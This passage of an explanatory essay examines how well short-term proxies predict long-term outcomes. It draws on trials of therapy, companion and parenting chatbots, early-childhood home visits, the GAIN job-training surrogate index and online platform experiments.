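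A chatbot built for therapy may also have little advantage over a general one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026), 147 adults used a therapy app, used ChatGPT or did neither for three weeks. Both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 scores by a little under half an SD compared with doing neither. On a second depression scale, which also measures how much depression interferes with life, the reductions were only 0.25 and 0.12 SD and could easily have been due to chance. The second scale alone would have provided little evidence that either chatbot worked.

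### Does more use mean more benefit?

Developers have engagement data on every user, so engagement would be a convenient proxy if people who used a therapy chatbot more also benefited more. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, studied 305 users of Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employed some of the researchers. After ten weeks, the users' PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 0.93 SD, and heavier use predicted more improvement.

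Everyone in the study started with a score of at least 10 for depression or anxiety, so some improvement was likely even without the chatbot, and there was no comparison group to show how much. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and kept only people who had filled in at least one later questionnaire. Users who feel better have more reason to keep talking to the chatbot and answering questionnaires, so engagement may partly be a result of improvement.

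The same doubt applies to the therapeutic alliance. In the Israeli trial, students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI improved more, but students may well come to trust whatever they are using as their anxiety eases. Users of Therabot and Ash rated the alliance about as highly as patients rate it with human therapists. That suggests people will accept a chatbot in this role, which matters if the alternative is no care, but it isn't evidence that they will recover.

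### Advice from a single conversation

Another tempting proxy for AIs that give advice is whether people follow the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, which reports a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies.

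GPT-4o was a very successful adviser if success is measured by whether people follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem with it said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. More than 60 percent followed the advice even when it was high-stakes.

Their well-being did not reflect that success. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a scale that combined several questionnaires. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conversations as giving people a temporary lift overall, so the dip was only relative to the hobby group. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and well-being was roughly back where it had started. A developer who relied on mood right after the conversation would have steered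 people away from their problems and toward their hobbies because of a difference that was no longer detectable weeks later.

People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of people who followed tips about their hobbies, probably because motivated people both act on advice and feel better. In each group, about 6 to 8 percent of people got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, which someone might have blamed on the advice if there had been no control group.

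Both groups in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial does not show that doing so is useless. It also provides little evidence about people who are seriously ill or who talk to a chatbot every day. The researchers used a filter to remove the few harmful replies before anyone saw them.

### Companion chatbots

Many people talk to chatbots for company. The main worry about this use is that people may enjoy each evening's conversation while their friendships slowly lapse. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, note that earlier studies asked people to chat for three to five weeks, but that most had no control group. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games.

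At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and their place in a community. Yet some Replika users thought the chatbot had helped them. The more human they considered it, the more they said it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). Their social health scores had no detectable relationship with how human they considered it. As in Cambridge-Somerville, people's opinion of the help they received did not reliably indicate its effects.

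The participants were paid volunteers, and the analysis included only the 155 who finished the study. Three weeks of short daily chats may also be too little to change anyone's friendships. People who seek out a companion chatbot and talk to it for hours could fare better or worse than these volunteers.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Those who were still deeply engaged with chatbots had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link.

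This is much weaker evidence of cause than a trial would provide, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbots more or less. Someone who loses friends may turn to a chatbot out of loneliness. The researchers also measured time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Only 439 people, or 37 percent, answered that survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

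The association is also small. A user whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with people, and each SD of time with people went with about 0.14 SD more well-being. Multiplying the two gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD.

An effect that small would matter little to one person, though it could add up across millions of users.

The randomised evidence suggests that a few weeks of light use neither helps nor harms most people's social lives. The correlations raise a concern about heavy use over a year, which no trial has tested. Heavier use correlated with improvement among Ash users and with lower well-being among Character.AI users, but the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot, and neither result establishes a cause. A company that rewards its chatbot for longer conversations, or trains it on users' ratings, cannot assume that doing so makes people healthier.

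### What early symptom change can predict

Symptom scores are the only measure here with reasonable evidence linking early change to later health. In ordinary psychotherapy, patients whose scores fall in the first few weeks tend to be in better health when treatment ends. If a patient's scores aren't falling, a therapist can try something else, and an AI could do the same. For the man with the headaches, a GAD-7 score that hasn't changed after six weeks would be a good reason to try a different approach, however much he enjoys the conversations.

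Early improvement may predict how a patient will fare without showing which treatment is better, as with the breast tumours that disappeared before surgery. Patients who improve quickly may have had milder problems or more support at home, and patients in a treatment that uses exposure may improve slowly at first because the treatment is hard to begin with.

Patients with depression who complete a course of cognitive therapy, which teaches people to question and test their gloomy thoughts, often have symptom scores similar to those of patients who complete a course of antidepressants. But if both groups then stop treatment, those who had cognitive therapy tend to relapse less often, probably because they keep using what they learned. The surrogacy condition therefore fails, because patients with the same score can have different risks of relapse depending on which treatment they received.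 Nobody yet knows whether the benefits of AI therapy last in the same way or end when people stop using it.

Symptom scores are more informative after a delay of several months. In the Oxford trial, very distressed patients who had received debriefing were doing worse at four months than those who had not, and they were still doing worse at three years, so the researchers could have got the direction of the effect right at four months. But this was a single small trial that found a lasting harm, so it offers only modest support for expecting a benefit at four months to last.

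Too few trials of AI therapy have long follow-up to calculate a trial-level association. The most useful change would be to end access to the chatbot when treatment ends, then give both groups the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 again six months and a year later, along with questions about work and time spent with other people. It would be wrong to leave ill people untreated on a waiting list for a year, so the comparison group would need some other treatment. This would also show whether the AI is better than what people could get without it.

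## Parenting support: a chatbot trial in rural Peru

Unlike a therapy chatbot, which exchanges messages with the person it is meant to help, a parenting chatbot exchanges messages with a parent in order to help a child. The advice has to change what the parent does, and that change then has to affect how the child develops. *Supporting Language Development through a Texting Program* (Loeb, Riis-Vestergaard and Simonsen, 2023) points out that such a programme can fail at either step.

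The early measures all concern the parent. Developers know within a day whether she has opened a message. Within weeks they can ask what she believes about raising children and how often she plays with, reads to and sings to her child, activities researchers call stimulation. The child's development takes much longer to change.

Effects tend to shrink along such a chain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot raises reported play by 0.3 SD and each SD of play adds 0.4 SD to a child's language. The developers would predict a gain of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 SD. If half of the reported increase comes from parents giving the answer they think is wanted, the real gain is 0.06 SD, and the developers could not detect the difference from the questionnaire alone.

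### The trial in Cajamarca

*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* (Fink, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) measured both parents and children. The trial enrolled 2,461 mothers with babies aged three to nine months in Cajamarca, a mostly rural region of the Andes, and randomised whole communities. The chatbot group had 1,174 mother-child pairs, the home-visit group had 317, and 970 got neither.

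The chatbot, Afini, sent a message every week through WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger or its own app, suggesting an activity to do with the child. A recommendation engine selected from activities written by experts, based on the child's age and development, the mother's use of the chatbot and her feedback on earlier suggestions. Mothers could also ask questions, read short articles and keep track of milestones. In the home-visit group, trained staff came every two weeks for 18 months, demonstrated activities and brought toys and books.

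When the children were about two and a half, assessors tested them directly with the Global Scales for Early Development, which measure overall development. The researchers did not tell the assessors which group a family was in, although some mothers may have mentioned it. The table gives effects in SD compared with the group that got neither programme, adjusted for differences at the start, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

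| Measure | Chatbot | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Child development, tested directly | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.30) |
| Stimulation, reported by the mother | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| Parenting beliefs, reported by the mother | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.18) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) |
| Support for the child's thinking, seen by an observer | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.23) |
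| Cost per child | $41 | $654 |

Both programmes helped the children, but by less than the researchers had hoped when they designed the trial to detect gains of 0.25 SD from the chatbot and 0.5 SD from the visits. The chatbot cost roughly $400 per SD of development, compared with $4,000 for the visits. These estimates leave out the parents' time, and their intervals are very wide, from $218 to $2,072 for the chatbot and from $2,181 to $136,340 for the visits.

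The trial does not show whether the recommendation engine improved the advice. That would have required a comparison group that received the same activities in a fixed order, as in the programming course in Taipei. The engine learned from what mothers used and liked, not from how their children developed.

Usage data would also have missed 166 of the 1,174 mothers in the chatbot group. Staff could not connect them because the mothers had no phone available or the setup failed. These families were poorer and less educated than the rest, and the mothers reported less stimulation at the start. Fink and colleagues kept them in the comparison.

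### What reported play would have predicted

If an official had been unable to test the children and had judged the two programmes by reported stimulation, the chatbot would have looked about one seventh as effective as the visits (0.04 / 0.29 ≈ 0.14). By the children's test scores, it was about two thirds as effective (0.11 / 0.17 ≈ 0.65). If the official had used parenting beliefs instead, the chatbot would have looked more effective than the visits.

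The trial is too imprecise to establish that reported stimulation is a poor proxy, though these results suggest it. If the chatbot had been one seventh as good as the visits, and the visits had raised development by 0.17 SD, the chatbot would have raised it by 0.17 / 7 ≈ 0.02 SD, which is at the very bottom of the chatbot's interval but still inside it. The chatbot could even have helped children more than the visits did, since a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the visits' advantage on the child development tests between −0.10 and 0.22 SD. The visits' advantage in stimulation, as reported by mothers, is much clearer, at about 0.12 to 0.38 SD.

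Without the adjustment, the mismatch is in the same direction but smaller. The chatbot's effect on reported stimulation is then 0.13 SD, about two fifths of the visits' effect, and its effect on child development is about four fifths of the visits' effect.

If the mismatch is real, the questionnaire may explain it. Mothers reported which of six activities, such as telling stories, singing or looking at picture books, someone had done with the child in the previous three days. A mother who already sang to her baby might learn from the chatbot to pause and let him respond, but her score would stay the same. The visitors brought picture books and coached mothers in person, so those mothers could do more of the listed activities and also had a good idea of what they were supposed to report.

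Ratings by observers who watched mothers and children together matched the children's results better. On support for the child's thinking, the chatbot's effect was again about two thirds of the visits' effect, but both intervals include zero, so the match could be due to chance.

### When parents' answers change meaning

A parenting programme teaches people to notice their own behaviour, which can change how they answer questions about it. In *Effectiveness of a blended in-person and online parenting programme in reducing violence*, Pongpaew, McCoy and colleagues tested a nine-week programme in rural Thailand with 240 caregivers, more than half of them grandparents. Nurses, not an AI, ran two meetings and seven weeks of group chats on the messaging app LINE.

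A month after the programme ended, 37 percent of caregivers in the programme group reported at least one incident of emotional abuse in the previous four weeks, compared with 16 percent of the control group, which had received no training. Reports had fallen in both groups since the start, but they fell more in the control group. After adjusting for each group's starting level, the rate in the programme group was 2.57 times as high as in the control group, with an interval from 1.27 to 5.20. The groups did not clearly differ in physical abuse.

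Pongpaew and colleagues suggest that the programme may have made caregivers more aware of what they were doing and more willing to disclose it. For example, a grandfather might shout at a boy ten times a month but report only four, because he didn't think the others worth mentioning. After the programme, he might shout eight times but recognise it more often and report six. His reported abuse would then rise by half even though he shouted a fifth less often.

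Another possibility is that some caregivers replaced hitting with shouting. The researchers think a change in reporting fits the results better than a real increase in emotional abuse, but they could not test this because they had only the caregivers' own reports. If greater awareness can lead caregivers to report more abuse even as their behaviour improves, reported improvements are just as doubtful, because caregivers may only have learned which answers are acceptable.

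That applies to a more encouraging trial in China. In *Effectiveness of a universal digital–human parenting intervention in promoting early childhood development*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) randomised 21 classes at one preschool, with 541 caregivers. For two and a half months, half the classes used a chatbot that followed fixed rules, alongside group chats led by headteachers and social workers. Afterwards, caregivers in the programme reported more stimulation than the control group and 13 percent less violence towards their children (interval 4 to 20 percent). Reported physical violence was 29 percent lower, while emotional violence was about the same in both groups. Caregivers reported every outcome, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may partly reflect what caregivers knew parents ought to do.

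The later results, which look far better, compare caregivers only with their own earlier answers, because the control group had started the programme by then. Reported violence was 62 percent below its starting level after six months and 66 percent below it after a year. Reports of emotional violence had already fallen substantially in the control group before it started the programme, which shows how much reports can change without it. By the one-year survey, 42 percent of the original group had stopped responding.

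The Chinese trial also gives a reason to distrust completion rates. Sixty percent of caregivers finished every chatbot module, far more than is usual for such programmes. Headteachers sent them frequent reminders, and their children received small rewards when they made progress. Some parents said they had clicked through modules just to mark them complete. When the researchers left out everyone who had completed fewer than 30 of the 37 to 39 modules, the estimated gain in stimulation rose from 1.79 to 2.46 points, but the estimated reduction in violence slipped from 13 to 12 percent.

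### A texting programme that parents liked

Loeb and colleagues avoided the problem of parents' reports by testing the children. Their Danish programme, TipsByText, sent parents of three- to six-year-olds three messages a week for eight months. On Monday, parents might read that children need to know that letters make up words. Wednesday's message would suggest looking for the letters of the child's name on signs, and Friday's would encourage parents to keep going and ask the child what sound each letter makes.

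Parents mostly approved. Tolmer's *Qualitative evaluation of TipsByText*, based on 50 long interviews, reports that many parents had become more aware of their children's language and had started many new activities. A developer with only these interviews would have expected the children to benefit.

Preschool or school staff tested nearly 3,000 children just after the programme. Those whose parents had received the messages scored 0.03 SD lower than the others, a difference well within the range of chance. A year later the difference was 0.00 SD. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.02 SD at the end of the programme, or 0.07 SD a year later.

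It is hard to say which step failed. Loeb and colleagues lean towards the second, because parents said in interviews that they were using the tips. The tips may not have matched what their children needed to learn. But parents who enjoy a programme are probably more willing to be interviewed about it, and 28 percent had unsubscribed by the end. Families who received the messages borrowed no more library books than the others, but this is only weak evidence that their behaviour stayed the same, because parents can do things like point out letters on signs without borrowing books.

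A version of the programme in San Francisco had done better. Among families in the poorest third, the first year's messages covered only literacy and produced a small gain that could have been chance. A later version that also covered mathematics and social skills raised literacy scores by 0.15 SD. Comparability can fail even when the programme has hardly changed. The Danish families were better off and probably had access to better preschool care, so their children may have had less to gain from the same kind of advice.

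A trial now under way could test the proxies for a chatbot that writes its own suggestions. Kalil, Koechlin and Michelini (2026), in *Chat2Learn-AI RCT*, plan to randomise 1,000 low-income American families. Half will receive conversation prompts and access to a language model that writes more prompts tailored to the child's interests. The programme was due to run from November 2026 to April 2027. The main outcome is the child's vocabulary, tested in person, but the researchers will also record parents' beliefs and how often parents text back. They expect to be able to detect a gain of about 0.15 SD, so they could easily miss a gain as small as the one from the chatbot in Peru.

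### From age two to adulthood

A child's test result at two and a half is a closer proxy for adult outcomes than a parent's answers, but it is still a proxy. The best evidence on later outcomes comes from Jamaica, where the kind of home visits used in Peru originated. Between 1987 and 1989, researchers in Kingston randomised 129 children aged 9 to 24 months who were much shorter than normal for their age, usually because of poor nutrition. For two years, health workers visited half of them every week to show their mothers how to play and talk with them, using homemade toys.

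*Effect of the Jamaica Early Childhood Stimulation Intervention on Labor Market Outcomes* (Gertler, Heckman and colleagues, 2021) follows up 95 of the children at about age 31. Those whose mothers had received the play visits earned 37 percent more than the others, up from 25 percent more at age 22. *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years* (Walker, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the visited group also had higher IQs, by 0.57 SD (interval 0.20 to 0.95), and fewer symptoms of depression. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the size of these benefits is uncertain.

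A larger programme in Colombia used the same approach, but its gains did not last. Andrew, Attanasio and colleagues (2018), in *Impacts 2 years after a scalable early childhood development intervention*, followed 1,419 children in 96 towns. After 18 months of weekly visits, the children's cognitive scores were 0.26 SD higher and stimulation at home was 0.53 SD higher. Two years later, the effect on cognition was −0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.17, and parents were doing no more with their children than parents in the control group.

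Andrew and colleagues think the early gains may have been too small to last. In Jamaica, the gain at the end of the visits had been 0.91 SD. The Jamaican children were also more deprived, and supervisors there met each visitor weekly, compared with about every nine weeks in Colombia. The fade-out could also have happened because parents stopped playing with their children when the visits ended. In Colombia, the effect on parents' behaviour faded along with the effect on children's scores.

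The gains in Peru, at 0.11 and 0.17 SD, were smaller than those that disappeared in Colombia, which is a reason to expect little of them to remain by the time the children start school. However, the two trials used different tests, and too few programmes have been followed for long enough to show how large an early gain must be to last.

Even if the early gains vanish, some benefit could appear later. *Effects of a parenting and unconditional cash transfer intervention on child development*, a follow-up study from Bangladesh, describes the hypothesis that early gains can fade from IQ scores in middle childhood and re-emerge as more complex skills in adolescence. Project STAR's adult results fit that pattern, but the Jamaican trial offers little support for it because its cognitive gains persisted throughout. The Peruvian children are now reaching school age. Almost none of the control families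 had received either programme when the trial ended, so Fink and colleagues could still test all three groups again.

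## Job training in California: predicting nine years from six quarters

The Peruvian children are still too young for anyone to know what their early test results will mean for their adult lives. A job-training trial in California followed its participants' employment for nine years, so economists could predict the later years using only the first few quarters and compare the prediction with what happened.

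Athey and colleagues used a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome built from several proxies. They argue that several proxies may together capture a treatment's whole effect even when no single one does. For example, an educational programme might raise later wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, so a test of only one of these would miss part of the benefit.

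### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. The trial shows who received the treatment and how their proxies changed, but is too recent to show the long-run outcome. Older records show the same proxies and the long-run outcome, but don't have to show who received the treatment. The analyst then takes three steps:

1. Use the older records to fit an equation that predicts the outcome from the proxies.
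2. Apply the equation to everyone in the trial, so that each person has a predicted outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people.

Suppose a trial of smaller classes raises reading scores by 0.10 SD and mathematics scores by 0.20 SD. In the older records, each SD of reading adds 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing high school among pupils with equal mathematics scores, and each SD of mathematics adds 6 points among pupils with equal reading scores. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise graduation by

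(0.10 × 4) + (0.20 × 6) = 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 percentage points.

An analyst who had only the reading scores would predict a smaller gain. If reading and mathematics have a correlation of 0.7, good readers tend to be good at mathematics too, so each SD of reading by itself goes with a graduation rate 4 + (0.7 × 6) = 8.2 points higher. The predicted gain would be 0.10 × 8.2 ≈ 0.8 points, half the prediction from both scores, because this programme improved mathematics more than its effect on reading would suggest.

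### What the index assumes

The index relies on three assumptions: the trial compares similar groups, which random assignment ensures; the proxies together satisfy the surrogacy condition; and the trial and the older records satisfy comparability.

An analyst needs data on the treatment, the proxies and the long-run outcome for the same people to test the surrogacy condition, and data on the proxies and the long-run outcome in both settings to test comparability. Someone who needs the index usually can't run either test, because the trial's long-run outcome is still years away.

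She can run a partial check while she waits. Athey and colleagues suggest, in the 2019 version of their study, treating a later proxy as if it were the outcome. If an index built from 18 months of employment correctly predicts the programme's effect after two, three and four years, she has more reason to trust its nine-year prediction.

### The test in Riverside

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside County randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Staff there urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties emphasised training more. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points and average earnings by $249 a quarter.

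Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run outcomes and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table shows their results for employment, in percentage points. The last column shows how much more Riverside residents in the programme worked over the nine years than those outside it with the same early records and background.

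| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index | Gap at equal proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index predicted that the programme would raise employment by 6.1 percentage points and quarterly earnings by $239. The actual effects were 6.4 points and $249. The programme's benefits were largest early on, so an official who assumed that the average effect over those six quarters would continue would have expected almost twice the true effect on employment. The simple average came close only after about 25 quarters of data.

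Fewer than six quarters of data were not enough to predict the effect accurately. With one quarter, the index predicted only about a sixth of the true effect. Athey and colleagues also found in 2019 that employment in any single quarter was generally a badly biased proxy, because the programme's effect rose and fell over time.

The economists chose six quarters with hindsight, since they could see which number gave the right answer. In a stricter test in the 2019 version, they learned a six-quarter index in Riverside and then applied it to the other three counties. The index correctly showed that the earnings gains were smallest in Los Angeles, and that those in Alameda and San Diego fell between Los Angeles's and Riverside's.

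The index also gave a more precise estimate than the nine-year data. In the 2019 results, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, was 1.1 points for the nine-year estimate and 0.7 for the index, about 35 percent lower. The 2025 study repeats the 35 percent figure, although the standard errors in its own results are 1.2 and 0.6. After the first few quarters, people gain and lose jobs for many reasons unrelated to the programme, and the index leaves out that variation.

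The one-quarter prediction of 1.1 points was far too low, yet an analyst would have been very confident in it. Its standard error was only 0.3, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.7.

### How large the error is when an assumption fails

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the part of the effect that the index misses when the surrogacy condition fails but comparability holds:

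true effect − index = average of [gap × ρ(s, x)(1 − ρ(s, x)) / (ρ(x)(1 − ρ(x)))].

The gap is the difference in the long-run outcome between treated and untreated people with the same proxies s and background x. ρ(x) is the share of people with background x who received the treatment, and ρ(s, x) is the share among those who also have proxies s. If half the people received the treatment and the proxies don't help identify them, the fraction equals 1 and the index misses the whole gap. If the proxies show that each person had either an 80 or a 20 percent chance of having been treated, the fraction is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64.

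Suppose smaller classes also improve behaviour, so that pupils in them are 2 points more likely to graduate than pupils with the same scores in larger classes. It is hard to tell which class a pupil was in from score gains of 0.10 and 0.20 SD, so the fraction is close to 1. The true effect is then about 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 points, more than double the prediction.

The Riverside results fit this formula well. In every row of the table, the predicted effect and the remaining gap add up to between 6.1 and 6.7 points, close to the true effect. Another analysis of the GAIN data, *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026), also reports that the surrogacy condition fails with two quarters of data but the test does not strongly reject it with six or more.

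Comparability failed in the Riverside test. Riverside residents worked 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter records, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But if that difference was about the same at every level of the proxies, the predictions would have been too high by the same amount for treated and untreated people, and subtracting one average from the other would have removed the error. A failure of comparability does more damage when the treatment moves people to proxy values where the difference between the two settings is larger or smaller.

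If either assumption is dropped, the six-quarter data can't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. Athey and colleagues calculated that the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points if they dropped the surrogacy condition, or from −7.6 to +19.4 points if they dropped comparability instead.

### Why employment was a favourable case

The first six quarters of employment are part of the outcome, which was average employment over 36 quarters. The programme raised employment by 11.7 points in those first six quarters, which contributes

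11.7 × 6 / 36 ≈ 1.95 points

to the nine-year average. Almost a third of the total effect of 6.4 points had therefore already happened, and the index had to predict only the rest. It also predicted employment from earlier employment, and people who have had steady work for a year are fairly likely to keep working. A child's test score is not an early instalment of adult earnings in this way. Athey and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can build a valid index for earnings from measures taken before people start work.

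A proxy can fail even if it is the same kind of measure as the outcome, when it is measured too early. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows this with an older trial of 445 people, whose training programme began in 1976. The analysis deliberately used 1975 earnings as the proxy for 1978 earnings. The programme could not have changed earnings from before it began, so the index missed about 92 percent of the true gain of $1,794. Because the trial was so small, a statistical check designed to catch bad proxies flagged the problem in only 15 percent of random splits of the data. In a trial of that size, an analyst has to rule out a bad proxy by knowing how the programme works.

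Even early measurements of the outcome itself can mislead if a programme requires people to give something up at first. Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people, takes them out of work while they train. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict weekly earnings in the fourth. The index predicted a gain of $7.05 a week, less than half the actual gain of $15.30. Young people who earn little because they are in training have better prospects than people in the older records who earned little because they could not find a job.

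### Nine trials in poorer countries

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on proxies less closely related to the outcome. They used nine randomised trials in development economics, of programmes that included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with long-run outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, they learned an index from the control group, used it to predict the treatment's long-run effect and compared the prediction with the actual effect.

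The index underestimated the effects by about 0.05 SD on average, roughly half of the average true effect of 0.105 SD. All five prediction methods tested gave underestimates. The standard errors were about half as large as those from the real long-run outcomes, a gain in precision that Athey and colleagues also found in California.

Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is missing proxies. For example, deworming might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, so an index that includes only schooling would miss part of the benefit. They also point to prediction methods that pull predictions toward the average. That explanation is less convincing. Even ideal predictions vary less than real outcomes, and this does not bias a comparison of group averages if the proxies capture everything the treatment changed.

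In these trials, checking how well an index predicted individual outcomes in the older records did not help identify bad indexes. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and a higher correlation did not go with a detectably smaller error in the estimated effect. A proxy, such as the disappearance of a breast tumour before surgery, can predict who will do well without capturing what a treatment changes.

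An earlier talk by Bernard shows how much a single proxy can change the index's predictions. In a Colombian trial that paid teenagers to stay in school, the index came close to the true effects on college enrolment and graduation after 12 years when the proxies included college enrolment after eight. When secondary-school enrolment was the only proxy, the index predicted almost no effect, although one version of the programme, which paid a $300 bonus for going on to college, had a clear benefit. College enrolment after eight years was an early measure of the outcome itself, like employment in Riverside.

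Bernard and colleagues suggest that analysts could treat the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but this would be risky for any one programme. The errors averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if they follow a bell curve, the prediction would be too high in almost three cases out of ten.

There are also theoretical reasons why an index might overestimate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a hidden shared cause, like the pupils' diligence in the first section, can inflate the prediction. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another reason. Suppose that employers in the older records gave extra training to people who did well in their first year, and that this training raised their later earnings. An index built from those records would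 treat the whole rise as a result of first-year success, so it would overestimate the benefit of a programme that improved the first year but led to no extra training. The paper proposes estimating what the later training contributed and removing it from the older records before building the index.

### Hidden causes and noisy proxies

Two extensions from January 2026 relax parts of the surrogacy condition but need other assumptions. Hung and Chen allow for a hidden cause, such as ability, that affects both early and later earnings. In the older records, low early earnings partly reflect low ability, so an ordinary index underestimates the later earnings of people whose early earnings are low because they are in training.

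Their method uses two extra measures that carry information about the hidden cause. Once the analyst accounts for that cause and for people's background, the first measure must be unrelated to the treatment, the proxies and the second measure. Once she also accounts for the proxies, the second measure must give no further information about the long-run outcome. The method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies.

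For Job Corps, the two measures were whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. The new method predicted a gain of $16.43 a week, much closer to the true gain of $15.30 than the ordinary index's prediction. Simply adding the two measures to the ordinary index as background information barely changed its prediction.

This close match is encouraging but not conclusive. The standard error was $7.92, so the confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, and the match may be partly luck. The assumptions are also debatable, because a certificate could help someone get an early job regardless of their ability, and fluent English could keep raising their pay for years.

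Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, deal with a different problem. They assume that the treatment works entirely through a few things nobody can observe directly, such as a person's skill, and that each proxy is a noisy reading of them. They also assume that all the relationships are linear and that the noise is unrelated to the treatment. Noise makes the index underestimate the effect, but adding more readings helps to average it out. In their simplest case, with k equally good readings of one hidden skill, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

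k × (variance of skill) / (k × (variance of skill) + (variance of noise)).

If the two variances are equal, one reading recovers half of the effect, four recover 80 percent and nine recover 90 percent. For many proxies, Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which keeps all of them but shrinks their weights. In simulations with several hidden traits, ridge regression did better than picking the ten proxies that seemed most important.

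Another test on GAIN used the method to predict employment in the ninth year alone. This was harder than predicting the nine-year average, because none of the proxies was part of the outcome. The predictions were more accurate when they used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and when they used earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment. But 32 quarters is eight years, so waiting that long to predict the ninth year saves very little time.

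Adding more short-term measures helps only if the treatment changes them by changing the underlying skill they are meant to measure. An AI tutor that gives away answers can raise every practice score without improving the student's skill, so averaging twenty scores would not correct the error.

### A library of tested indices

An analyst usually cannot test an index in the trial where she needs it, so Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have already passed such tests. For each long-run outcome, such as earnings, survival or years of education, researchers would record the smallest set of proxies that had correctly predicted the results of several long trials. If six quarters of employment and earnings proved sufficient for many job-training programmes, analysts could use that index for a new one with some confidence. They have invited other researchers to contribute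 indices that match the long-run results of an experiment.

The library would still depend on someone running long trials. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners in the technology industry agreed that nobody can validate an index without at least some long-run experiments. Contributors would also need to submit the failures and describe each programme and its participants. GAIN on its own would suggest that 18 months of employment data are enough to judge job training, but Job Corps shows that even data from the second and third years can miss half the benefit when participants spend their early months in training instead of at work.

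## Online platforms: comparing short and long experiments

Unlike researchers in job training and schooling, online platforms have many randomised experiments on how people behave, some of them long enough to check the short-term result against a later one. Booking.com alone runs more than 25,000 a year. In a typical experiment, a platform shows a random group of users a new ranking of posts and leaves everyone else with the old one. Most experiments last between three days and three months, but the company usually wants to know how many people will still use the service in six months or a year. *Evaluating for the long term* reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded about predicting long-term results from short-term ones.

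### How often the short result holds

Most of these experts did not worry much that a change with good early results would turn out to do harm. They thought such reversals were rare, and that published research makes them seem more common than they are because they are more interesting. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction.

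The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. Effects can also grow. When the music service Pandora varied how many adverts people heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

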